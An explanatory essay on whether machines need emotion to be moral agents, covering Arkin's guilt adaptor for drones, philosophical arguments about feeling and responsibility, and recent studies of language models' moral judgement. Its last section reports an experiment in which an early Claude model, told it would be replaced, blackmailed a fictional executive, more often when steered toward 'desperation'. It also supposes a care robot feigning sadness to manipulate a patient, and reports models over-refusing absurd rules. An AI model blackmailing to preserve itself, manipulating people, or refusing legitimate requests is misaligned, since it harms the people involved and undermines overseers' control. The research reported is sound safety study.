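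In the designers' example, a drone on a mission of medium importance bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The designers count this as one unit of excess deaths and one of excess damage, and there is no criticism or threshold to include:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The drone's maximum guilt is 100, but its most destructive weapons are disabled at a lower level, so it loses its bombs and continues with missiles. Its second attack also kills more civilians than it predicted, which raises its guilt to the maximum. The drone then loses all its weapons, though it can still fly reconnaissance. Its guilt cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides the system.

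The designers chose these numbers arbitrarily for illustration, but the structure of the rule matters whatever the numbers are. On a highly important mission, the same two deaths and ruined building would add only 38.5 points. If the drone had predicted the two deaths and the target had been important enough to allow them, they would have added at most 1.5. The points added therefore depend much more on how badly the robot misjudged the harm than on how many people it killed.

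The adaptor reproduces one useful function of guilt, greater caution after doing harm. It leaves out the wish to make amends, which the psychological model behind it treats as part of guilt. It also doesn't help the robot understand its mistake. A person who felt guilty about the bombing might ask why she had thought the street was empty, whereas the drone switches to a smaller weapon. The designers planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but had not yet built it.

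IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that the software starts working only after the weapon has committed an atrocity, and adds that guilt works the same way in people. The objection is partly unfair, because the governor checks attacks beforehand. The comparison with guilt isn't quite right either, since people also avoid doing things they expect to feel guilty about. The clerk may push the envelope back because she knows how she would feel that evening, and the adaptor has no equivalent of this.

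Arkin therefore holds only a weak form of the claim that emotion distorts moral judgement. He wants to keep fear and anger out of robots but to imitate emotions that restrain people. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hopes to add compassion, empathy and remorse, particularly to robots that look after children or old people.

### Compassion as a check on killing

Arkin's critics think compassion matters at least as much in war. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report produced with a Harvard clinic, argues for banning fully autonomous weapons before any country has them. It argues that such weapons would lack human qualities that, in addition to the law, help prevent the killing of civilians. Human Rights Watch's announcement, which Common Dreams (2012) republished, says the weapons could not feel compassion for their victims and that autocrats could abuse them. A dictator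 who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that some will refuse when they see who is in it, but he would not have to worry about this with robots.

Arkin and colleagues reply that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion. These laws protect civilians, the wounded and people who surrender, so a robot that strictly obeyed them would treat these people as a compassionate soldier would, even on days when a human soldier felt no compassion.

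This reply works only where the law forbids an attack, but compassion may matter most when the law permits one. Arkin has since recognised this problem. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he, Wagner and colleagues discuss child soldiers, whom a soldier may legally shoot in self-defence but might try hard not to. They propose rating autonomous weapons with a number for legal compliance and letters for abilities beyond it, including help with such dilemmas. The scheme does not include emotion. Its development was partly funded by DARPA, the US military research agency.

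The reply also assumes that whoever owns the robot wants it to obey the law. A dictator could remove the governor, and even in Arkin's design an operator who accepts responsibility may be able to override the guilt limit. A commander can't switch off a soldier's compassion so easily, though he may be able to wear it down, as Himmler did when he praised his officers for enduring the sight of corpses.

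Neither side has good evidence about how often compassion prevents a killing. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Arkin presents this as a military failing, but his critics could read it as a sign that most people are reluctant to kill. The historian Roger Spiller later questioned whether Marshall had collected such figures systematically. Even if the figures are right, the men may have held their fire out of fear rather than compassion, and their targets were enemy soldiers, not civilians.

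The ethics-training study slightly supports Human Rights Watch's argument. Before the training, 34 of the 397 soldiers said they had seen a comrade treat a non-combatant brutally, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating one. Soldiers sometimes restrain each other, though the study doesn't show whether compassion, discipline or fear of punishment led them to do so.

Compassion also weakens with distance. Arkin cites historians and psychologists who argue that long-range weapons let people kill without thinking of their victims as human beings. Replacing a drone pilot in Nevada with software may therefore remove less compassion than replacing a soldier at a checkpoint.

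### Recognising feelings without having them

The machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson think an ethical robot should recognise people's feelings without having feelings itself. A robot that helps a patient into the bath, for example, should notice that she is frightened and slow down, but it needn't feel sorry for her. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons say that ethical machines could make and act on ethical decisions without being full moral agents. They consider this an advantage, because they don't want machines that can act unethically, and they want people to blame the designers when something goes wrong.

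A swindler can recognise people's feelings without being kind. The Andersons' robot would need principles in place of the concern for others that guides people. Recognising feelings could still help a weapon save lives by distinguishing a terrified man running for cover from an attacker. Some supporters of a ban say robots can't understand emotions, but Don Howard replies in his Big Questions Online essay that only research can settle what machines can do. Even if he is right, a weapon could recognise terror without being moved by it, and Human Rights Watch thinks being moved by it is what restrains soldiers.

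Human Rights Watch argued that only human judgement can decide whether an attack's military advantage outweighs the harm to civilians. The debate about human judgement continued at a US Army Command and General Staff College symposium, where Vincent Bain (2026) said in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* that ethical concerns about killing had not diminished as weapons came to need little or possibly no human involvement.

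Arkin's governor searches for the weapon and aim most likely to destroy the target with the least civilian harm, but the people who plan the mission have to supply a figure for how important the target is. Their fear or anger can influence that figure. A robot without emotions would then carry out their judgement, including any distortion in it.

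## Whether a machine without feelings could be a moral agent

Commanders would still be responsible for what Arkin's robots did, because the robots would only carry out their orders. A machine could itself be responsible only if it were a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and can rightly be held responsible for what it does. Suppose the town replaces the clerk in its planning office with software that reads applications and decides their order. The builder offers the software money to move his file to the top. It refuses and explains that this would be unfair to the people ahead of him. It may have refused for a moral reason, or it may have produced the right words without having any reason.

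### What the machine might lack

The software might lack the feeling of guilt, whatever guilt does for people, or experience of any kind. Arkin's drone, for example, does part of what guilt does without feeling anything. A psychopath feels little guilt but is fully conscious. There might even be conscious beings that see and hear but never feel pleasure, pain or emotion. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, accepts that such beings are conceivable, so she bases her case against machines as moral agents on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, rather than on consciousness in general.

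Arguments about machines can easily confuse feeling, function and consciousness. Evidence that people who feel little guilt treat others badly shows at most that people need what guilt does for them. It does not show that a machine without consciousness, and therefore without guilt, cannot be a moral agent. If the machine could do what guilt does by other means, its lack of consciousness might not matter. But showing that a machine can do this would not prove that it has everything a moral agent needs, because moral agency may require the feeling itself.

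Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and asks whether the result could be a moral agent. Semler thinks a moral agent must have moral concepts and be able to act intentionally, respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong, and argues that none of this requires consciousness. The robot would need to be able to use information in memory and reasoning, but would not need to feel anything.

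Intentional action is the easiest case because it requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which people often have without any accompanying feeling. For example, a traveller who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, and a teacher who looks for a pen wants to write on the board. But both are conscious, so these examples can't show that a being with no experiences could have beliefs. To argue that one could, Semler relies on the main theories of belief, which define a belief by what it represents, how it makes someone behave or what it causes, rather than by how it feels.

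Semler claims only that such a robot is possible. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have no beliefs or desires and therefore cannot act intentionally.

### No moral judgement without emotion

Four arguments aim to show that a machine without feelings could never be a moral agent. One applies the making version of the necessity claim directly to machines:

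1. A moral agent must be able to make moral judgements.
2. Nobody can make a moral judgement without emotion.
3. A machine without feelings has no emotions.
4. Therefore a machine without feelings cannot be a moral agent.

The case of Damasio's patient Elliot suggests that people can make moral judgements without much emotion. But Elliot learned right from wrong while his emotions were intact, and a machine has no such past. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno similarly argues that people need emotions as they grow up to grasp what "morally wrong" means. Semler answers that people mostly form concepts from examples, without noticing, and that a machine could also learn from examples or definitions. The examples would come from people who have emotions, so the machine's judgements might depend on human feeling even if the machine had none.

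The claim that a machine without feelings has no emotions is also disputable. On Nussbaum's theory, a machine might have emotions if it could judge that something mattered to its own life, though that life would have to be able to go well or badly for it. The claim fits better with Prinz's body-based theory, which already has trouble with the tired judge.

### No understanding of harm without having felt pain

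Another argument concerns what a machine could understand:

1. A moral agent must understand why it is wrong to hurt people.
2. Only a being that has felt pain can understand this.
3. A machine without feelings has never felt pain.
4. Therefore a machine without feelings cannot be a moral agent.

Nerantzi and Véliz both hold that understanding harm requires "experiential knowledge of pain". Rodogno makes a related claim, that someone without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means. In an analogy that Semler describes, Rodogno compares such a person to a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light coming from whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but she can't grasp why some colours seem calm or cheerful, because that depends on how they look.

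Semler replies that the blind woman still has the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and might even guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. This is a good argument that she can have the concept without the experience, but a weaker one about understanding, because how pain feels seems to explain why people should not cause it, while how red looks doesn't explain why drivers should stop at a red light.

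Semler borrows a list of the abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw conclusions about similar cases. None of these abilities seems to require consciousness. People also understand the importance of experiences they have never had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what octopus pain is like.

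But all of these people have felt some kind of pain. Véliz says this is enough, just as someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler admits that no known being understands morality without being conscious, but asks why feeling a little pain should help someone understand so much of morality when detailed knowledge about pain doesn't help them understand any of it.

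The sex offender who hadn't minded being frightened shows that having an experience isn't enough to understand why it matters. But he apparently hadn't experienced fear as something bad, which supports Véliz. A machine could know that pain is bad because people say so, and could reason from this to new cases. It would then understand morality better than the trainee who knows only the handbook's rule about bribes. It might still understand less than most adults do, but moral agents don't all understand morality equally well, and nobody has shown that the missing part is essential.

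### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves in exactly the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a "moral zombie", which would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, could be a moral agent. She argues that it could not, and that algorithms resemble it in making decisions about people while feeling nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

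1. A moral agent must govern itself and respond to moral reasons.
2. Only a being to which something matters can do this.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. Therefore a being that cannot feel is not a moral agent.

Suppose a robot sees a man struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says that the man's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. If a woman tells a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing, that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, it will step off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain.

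Some of Véliz's other examples don't support the claim about feeling. A killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about what it has done, and software that finds poor people to recruit for worthless colleges can't leave for a more ethical job. These machines can't revise their goals, but a zombie soldier would by definition desert whenever a human soldier would. Véliz answers that the zombie's goals still wouldn't be its own, because it couldn't feel that it approved of them. Her case against zombies therefore depends on the claim that nothing matters to a being without feelings.

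Semler divides responding to moral reasons into three steps. For example, a man might have to choose between a short route home that would injure a bystander and a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice the danger, treat it as a reason against the short route, and take the longer one because of it. He would also have to choose differently if the bystander weren't there. A machine could do all of this without feeling anything. Semler adds that if we learned that someone's feelings had played no part in a series of good moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had ignored the moral reasons.

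Véliz's deeper objection, following Hume, is that belief alone moves nobody to act morally. She argues that people are moved partly by imagining the pleasure or pain they might cause. Semler replies that few philosophers think people act only to gain pleasure or avoid pain, and that people sometimes help others for those others' sake. This doesn't quite answer Véliz, because compassion can move someone who isn't aiming at their own pleasure.

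Semler's better answer is that desires need not be feelings. On the most popular theory, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, so a machine could want other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than humans do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. Hume thought that some calm passions are known more by their effects than by how they feel, so one can agree with him that action needs desire and still deny that it needs feeling. A thermostat doesn't want the room to be warm, so a desire must be more than a state that causes behaviour. But the extra requirement may be flexible reasoning rather than feeling.

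Véliz argues that morality can't be reduced to rules. A programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry, but then it could not vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception, but new cases would keep appearing. Semler replies that this is a problem with programming machines by rules, not with their lack of consciousness. Véliz also warns that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies responsible for them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine a moral agent, but it isn't evidence that no machine could be one.

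### Blame without guilt or punishment

The British philosopher Peter Strawson argued in 1962 that holding people responsible is bound up with feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. In a passage that Gunnemyr and Touborg quote, he describes them as "essentially reactions to the quality of others' wills towards us". If someone steps on your hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. An argument against machine agency can start from this account:

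1. A moral agent must be a fitting target of blame.
2. Blame is fitting only towards a being that can take part in resentment and guilt and can suffer from punishment.
3. A machine without feelings can do none of these things.
4. Therefore a machine without feelings cannot be a moral agent.

The second premise goes beyond the passage from Strawson, which mentions good will, ill will and indifference but not suffering. Philosophers often appeal to fairness to get from the passage to the premise. Nerantzi explains that, for Strawson's followers, blame is a burden, and it would be unfair to place it on someone who can't understand moral demands. This argument works less well for machines. Resentment doesn't burden a machine that can't suffer, so blaming the machine may be pointless, but it is hard to see how it could be unfair.

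Véliz objects that punishing a robot would be pointless. Locking it in a cell would be a show, she says, because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it. Semler's thesis unintentionally supports her, because it allows treatment that sounds more like maintenance than punishment. If a machine has no welfare or rights, then on Semler's view people could punish it for wrongs it hadn't committed, or before it had done anything, as long as this produced good results.

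One reply to the argument from blame draws on the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone means demanding that he justify what he did. Nerantzi reports that this view makes it easier to hold psychopaths responsible, because someone who sees no reason not to injure you has still taken a position on whether your injury matters. By the same standard, planning software that could defend its decisions, recognise a bad one and correct it might be answerable for them even if it felt no remorse.

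Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that companies already show how guilt could work without feeling. A company that has spilled oil can accept that it is at fault, pay compensation, submit to outside control and change the procedures that led to the spill. Semler agrees that a company or a machine could be responsible in this way, but thinks people sometimes also want whoever caused the damage to feel bad about it. So a machine could be responsible even if people could not hold it responsible in every way they hold each other responsible. This is the best reply, though Semler accepts that it will not convince philosophers who put emotion at the centre of responsibility. Of the four arguments, this one relies most directly on feeling, because a machine that did everything guilt leads people to do would still not give a victim the remorse she may want.

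### The comparison with psychopaths

Newspapers often compare AI systems to psychopaths. Nerantzi takes the comparison seriously and starts with Jack Abbott, a convicted criminal and diagnosed psychopath who wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Software that learns about emotions from text might seem to be in a similar position.

Nerantzi compares AI systems designed to choose whatever action best achieves a given goal with people who lack empathy and remorse. The comparison is with people disciplined enough to do well in business, not with impulsive criminals. Both the systems and these people lack moral emotions, can work out effective means to their ends, and can imitate emotions they don't have. If a system's only goal is to win at chess, for example, blackmailing its opponent may be an effective way to do so. A customer-service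 program can detect anger in someone's words and reply soothingly.

However, psychopaths and AI systems lack moral emotions for different reasons. Psychopaths are conscious humans who could in principle feel guilt but don't, whereas there isn't enough evidence that AI systems feel anything. Psychopaths can also choose and reconsider their own goals in a way Nerantzi thinks AI systems cannot.

Comparing a machine without feelings to a psychopath is most misleading about selfishness. Nerantzi says both calculate their own interest, but a machine that feels nothing has no comfort or pleasure to seek. It pursues whatever goal its makers gave it, which could be selfish, harmless or kind. Psychopaths are dangerous because they care only about themselves, whereas a machine might be dangerous because its goal leaves out something that matters to people. Giving the machine guilt would not necessarily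 correct that goal.

Comparing machines with psychopaths is a useful test of consistency in criminal law. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible, because the insanity defence covers people who are deluded or don't know right from wrong, not people who know and don't care. Most legal scholars deny that AI systems could be criminally responsible, partly because the systems lack moral emotions. Nerantzi argues that anyone who relies on that reason should also consider excusing psychopaths. If courts are right to convict psychopaths, then a lack of moral emotion isn't enough to rule out criminal responsibility for machines.

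Nerantzi points out that someone could hold psychopaths responsible but excuse machines because machines aren't conscious, can't suffer or can't choose their own goals. Comparing the two therefore tests only arguments about moral emotions, and doesn't show that courts should try machines. Even Lagioia and Sartor, who think some AI systems could meet the requirements for criminal responsibility, see nothing to gain from punishing them.

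### Whether the appearance of emotion is enough

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh accepts that a robot that only followed rules would be a dangerous kind of psychopath, but thinks engineers might one day build robots that learn to appear to have emotions. Such robots would be "quasi-moral", which he thinks may be less troubling than it sounds, because people also judge one another by appearances. The clerk's colleagues can't see her guilt, so they respond to her blush and her apology. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), Coeckelbergh had already considered the moral significance of how artificial agents appear and perform.

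Semler objects that people rely on each other's appearances because they can assume that other humans have feelings. A colleague's blush is evidence of guilt because blushing and guilt usually go together in humans. If engineers designed a robot to blush and knew that it felt nothing, its blush would not be evidence of guilt. Semler thinks the same about friendship. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, say they love it, and their feelings may be real and may make them less lonely, but the relationship is one-sided if the chatbot feels nothing.

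The objection is strongest when everyone knows that the machine has no feelings. If nobody could tell, people would have to rely mostly on appearances, and Coeckelbergh's proposal would be more tempting. But it would still be advice about how to treat machines that might have feelings, and wouldn't show that appearing to have emotions makes something a moral agent. Displays of emotion also carry a risk. Nerantzi thinks that when a machine imitates empathy and can still calculate, there is reason to expect manipulation. A care robot that looked sad when a patient refused her medicine might get her to take it by making her falsely believe that it was sad.

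### Platonic, Kantian and Humean answers

Plato would hardly reject the planning software for lacking fear or hunger. Given his distrust of pleasure and pain in the *Phaedo*, he would also be unlikely to think that people learn what is good by feeling pain. But in the *Phaedrus*, reason has its own longings. On a Platonic view, a machine might therefore reach correct moral verdicts without anger or appetite, but it would be a moral agent only if it also loved what is good. Plato doesn't discuss whether something could love the good without feeling anything.

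Kant held that a moral agent needs freedom as well as reason. Sanwoolu (2025) argues that AI systems do not qualify because they lack freedom. A Kantian agent gives the moral law to itself and could resist the causes acting on it, whereas an AI system works from rules, goals and data that come from outside it.

People get their first values from parents and teachers, so the outside origin of a machine's values can't be the whole objection to calling it a moral agent. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) give a better reason in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They compare current AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, because others impose the systems' values and the systems can't critically revise them. A future machine that could revise its values critically would come closer to Kantian autonomy, though a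 strict Kantian would still ask whether it was free.

A machine with no goals that could conflict with duty would be like Kant's angel and would not need respect. But if a company trained the planning software to maximise fees, the software would have something like an inclination, which could conflict with fairness. Without moral feeling, it might resemble Kant's "morally dead" human.

Sanwoolu thinks a machine could still behave as Kant says people should. Before acting, it would form a maxim, or principle of action, and test whether everyone could act on it. For example, the planning software could reject the principle of moving files forward for money, because if every office did this, there would be no queue to pay to jump. Sanwoolu uses only this test because Kant's other formulas refer more directly to rational will and autonomy. In the University of Kansas's *AI can imitate morality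 without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she compares the machine to a child who imitates honest adults before becoming a full moral agent.

One difficulty is that the result of Kant's test depends on how someone describes the action. "Break a promise when it is convenient" fails the test, but "break a promise that someone forced you to make" may not. Kantians say that people use practical judgement to find the right description. Sanwoolu suggests that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can do something equivalent because they are sensitive to context. But a system can be sensitive to context and still pick out the wrong features of it, so this would need evidence. Even if the proposal works, the software would do what duty requires without being motivated by duty, though this might not matter to the people affected as long as it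 behaved correctly.

Hume's view gives different answers depending on how it is read. If a moral judgement is itself a feeling of approval or disapproval, a machine without feelings makes no moral judgements and can't be a moral agent. If a moral judgement is instead a belief about how people would feel, as on Kauppinen's reading, a machine could make one, and might be less biased because it has no friends to favour. It would still need a desire in order to act on that belief, so a Humean could count it as a moral agent only by rejecting Véliz's view that desires must be felt. Whether or not it counted as a moral agent, the machine would be applying distinctions that exist only because other beings have feelings.

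### Decisions that should stay with humans

Even if a machine without feelings were a moral agent, people might not want it to make every moral decision. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) argues that there can be a reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker to an equally competent unconscious one. One reason is that an unconscious machine could wrong people but couldn't be wronged itself, because it would have no welfare of its own. Another is that it couldn't share anyone's feelings. Formosa and colleagues likewise think it could have duties to others while nobody had duties to it. Both arguments depend on the premise that only conscious beings can be wronged, which some philosophers deny.

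Semler's thesis contrasts a mechanic with a military commander. The mechanic has to decide whether a customer may jump the queue to get home sooner to her sick cat. The customer needs someone to consider her claim fairly, and a machine could do that as well as a person. The commander has to decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks the soldier deserves a commander who shares a bond of trust with her and will have to live with the decision. The planning office is more like the garage, so the town could use the software there if the software were a moral agent. Semler opposes leaving moral decisions to today's systems, even when their answers are accurate, because what should be somebody's action would become mere behaviour.

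A machine might be fine as a doctor for a single screening, but a patient with a long illness may want a doctor who feels the seriousness of what is happening to her. Semler would keep machines off juries altogether. Jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers, and a machine could never be in the defendant's position of facing a punishment that would hurt.

Companies can't serve on juries either, which fits Semler's view. One objection is that a jury as a group has no consciousness, but Semler answers that its members do. A harder problem is that Semler compares equally competent humans and machines. Anger and sympathy sometimes mislead human jurors, and a machine without them might convict fewer innocent people. A defendant who had done nothing wrong could reasonably prefer the jury most likely to recognise his innocence, even if none of its members could feel sorry for him.

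## Moral judgement and emotion-like states in language models

Comparing human jurors with machines assumes that machines can judge as well as people can. The most likely candidates are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. They then train it further to play a character, usually a helpful assistant.

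A model that feels nothing but makes good moral judgements would seem to refute the claim that such judgements need emotion. If emotion is what distorts human judgement, such a model should also judge more steadily than any human. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on both ideas.

### How well language models judge moral cases

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He separates recognising and understanding moral reasons from being disposed to act on them, and most of his laboratory's tests concern recognition and understanding. In these tests, an answer counts as good if it is well argued and falls within the range society finds acceptable, so a dilemma can have more than one good answer.

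The laboratory's first test, in 2025, had only twelve cases. Judges rated the models' analyses at least as highly as people's, without knowing which were which. The models did worse when the researchers padded the cases with irrelevant detail. In a later test with 1,000 cases, padding hardly affected which morally relevant features the models picked out, though Lazar admits that this test may be too easy to reveal differences between good models.

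*MoReBench* (2025) found weaker performance. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 human-written criteria for what a good analysis should include. The best models scored only about 60 to 70 per cent.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers had written rubrics, or marking schemes, listing everything an analysis might mention, while the models had written essays, which never include every consideration. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, GPT-5.4 88.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6 per cent. Their essays had scored 70.9, 68.2 and 71.9 per cent respectively. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's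 own requirement of generality. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' essay scores by 18.4 points on average.

These results are better evidence that models can identify the relevant considerations in a moral case than that they can weigh them. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, captured 85.7 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its essays scored only 54.1. A long list will also include more of the philosophers' points than a short one. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into an argument are different abilities.

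Lazar's laboratory has found clearer weaknesses in how models respond to users who want help getting round rules. OpenAI's GPT models refused almost as often when the rules were unjust or absurd as when refusal was justified. Grok helped with nearly everything, including many harmful requests, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling when to refuse. The psychopathic inmates Blair studied also failed to separate moral rules from conventional ones, but Lazar attributes the GPT models' failure to training that rewards obedience rather than to a missing ability.

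Another test measured whether models' preferences were coherent. For example, a model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it after the researchers improve that outcome. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for GLM 4.5 Base, which had not had the later training that gives a model its character. Developers have since released stronger models than those in the rubric test, so that test's scores may understate what current models can do.

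### Competence learned from people who feel

Lazar asks whether a morally competent model without feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. If the model's verdicts were real moral judgements, they would be a serious problem for Prinz, who holds that moral judgements consist of emotions such as anger and guilt.

But language models learn from the writing of people who have emotions. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, point out that moral discussion in news and social media reflects the writers' emotional reactions. A model may learn the links between those reactions and moral verdicts without having any emotional reactions itself. Its competence at moral judgement would then depend indirectly on human emotion.

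This objection is consistent with the version of sentimentalism that Kauppinen describes, in which people can learn moral rules from others whose emotions first spread those rules. A language model may have learned all its verdicts this way, so its success is not evidence against that version or against the view that human beings need emotion to learn right from wrong.

However, the objection does not show that the models' competence depends on emotion. The people who wrote the training text also got hungry, but it does not follow that a model's arithmetic depends on hunger. A rationalist can say that the models learned from the arguments in the text and that the writers' feelings added nothing. Settling this would require a large body of moral writing by people who had never felt emotion, and no such writing exists.

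Lazar also asks why models learn good moral reasoning from training text that contains a great deal of bad moral reasoning. Perhaps good arguments fit together better than bad ones, which would favour the rationalist view. Or perhaps later training selects the good reasoning, in which case it would still depend on human preferences and the feelings behind them.

It is also unclear whether a model makes moral judgements or only predicts what people would say. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy 2025) proposes assessing models by their behaviour, without assuming that they understand anything. That is sensible for a town deciding whether to install planning software, but it can't show whether the software understands its judgements or knows only the rules.

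### Adding emotion to a moral case

Emotion in the text a model reads could worsen its moral verdicts even if the model has no feelings. In April 2026 Saim and Jiang reported a test based on 4,678 disputed situations from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had GPT-5.1 write two altered versions of each situation, one with a positive emotion added and one with a negative emotion. For example, one user had bought a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, and in the altered versions the user did so "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

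The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in sets of four. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They counted how often adding an emotion made the unreasonable claims in a set get higher ratings than the reasonable ones.

| Model | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion | Sets reversed (positive / negative) |
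|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

The changes in ratings come from the forum situations, and the reversals come from the claims about desert. Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones often lowered them. Smaller models' judgements changed more than those of larger models.

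Some of these changes in the ratings may be reasonable, because the added emotion belongs to the person in the story, not to the judge, and how someone feels about an act can matter morally. Remorse raised the models' ratings although it is a negative emotion, and a human judge might also be more lenient towards someone who is sorry. Joy at cutting off a teenage daughter's internet access might suggest callousness. A reversal is harder to justify, because all four claims in a set received the same pair of emotions.

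Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the forum situations. The average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion added and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' bias, but four raters are too few to establish this, and the raters disagreed a good deal. Each rater also saw all three versions, so they may have noticed the added words and discounted them.

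In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (February 2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues came closer to the experiments on incidental disgust by putting a short, unrelated story before each moral question. The story might describe a foul smell, a pleasant picnic or getting ready for work. On easy questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant story lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average probability of choosing the moral option by about 30 percentage points.

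Most of that fall had little to do with emotion. An unpleasant story lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with a neutral one in any of the models, so irrelevant text of any kind was enough to disturb Llama-3.2-3B. Emotional content mattered much more in another test. When Gemma-3-4B judged other people's everyday behaviour, an unpleasant story raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 53 points compared with a neutral one. On longer, more complicated dilemmas, the models' verdicts still shifted, but in no consistent direction.

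The effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help. One chain of reasoning written by Qwen3-4B included the possibility that a user with a messy roommate might be in a bad mood, and what such a person would be likely to do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour, and that models learn this pattern. If so, the model is predicting how an annoyed person would act and need not have any state that resembles annoyance.

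Lazar's laboratory used some of the same distracting stories in its 1,000-case test and found that models still identified the morally relevant features. The two results are compatible, since a model can list everything that matters about a hit-and-run and still give a different verdict on it. Incidental disgust barely changes people's verdicts, so a lack of feelings does not seem to have made small models steadier than people.

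### Patterns for emotions inside Claude

Experiments that change only the words a model reads can't show what happens inside it. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried to find out in a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026).

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out their method in detail:

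1. They chose 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and 100 story topics.
2. They had Claude write 12 stories for every combination of emotion and topic, 205,200 in all.
3. They fed the stories back into Claude and averaged its activations for each emotion, leaving out the opening of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear.
4. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions from the average for each one.
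5. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral conversations.

The remaining pattern is stronger in stories about one emotion than in stories about the others. Similar emotions had similar patterns. The patterns also responded to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker as the researchers raised the stated dose towards a lethal level.

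To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was running, a technique called steering. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that strengthening the "desperate" pattern while suppressing the "calm" one raised the rate to 72 per cent, and that steering the other way reduced it to 0. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

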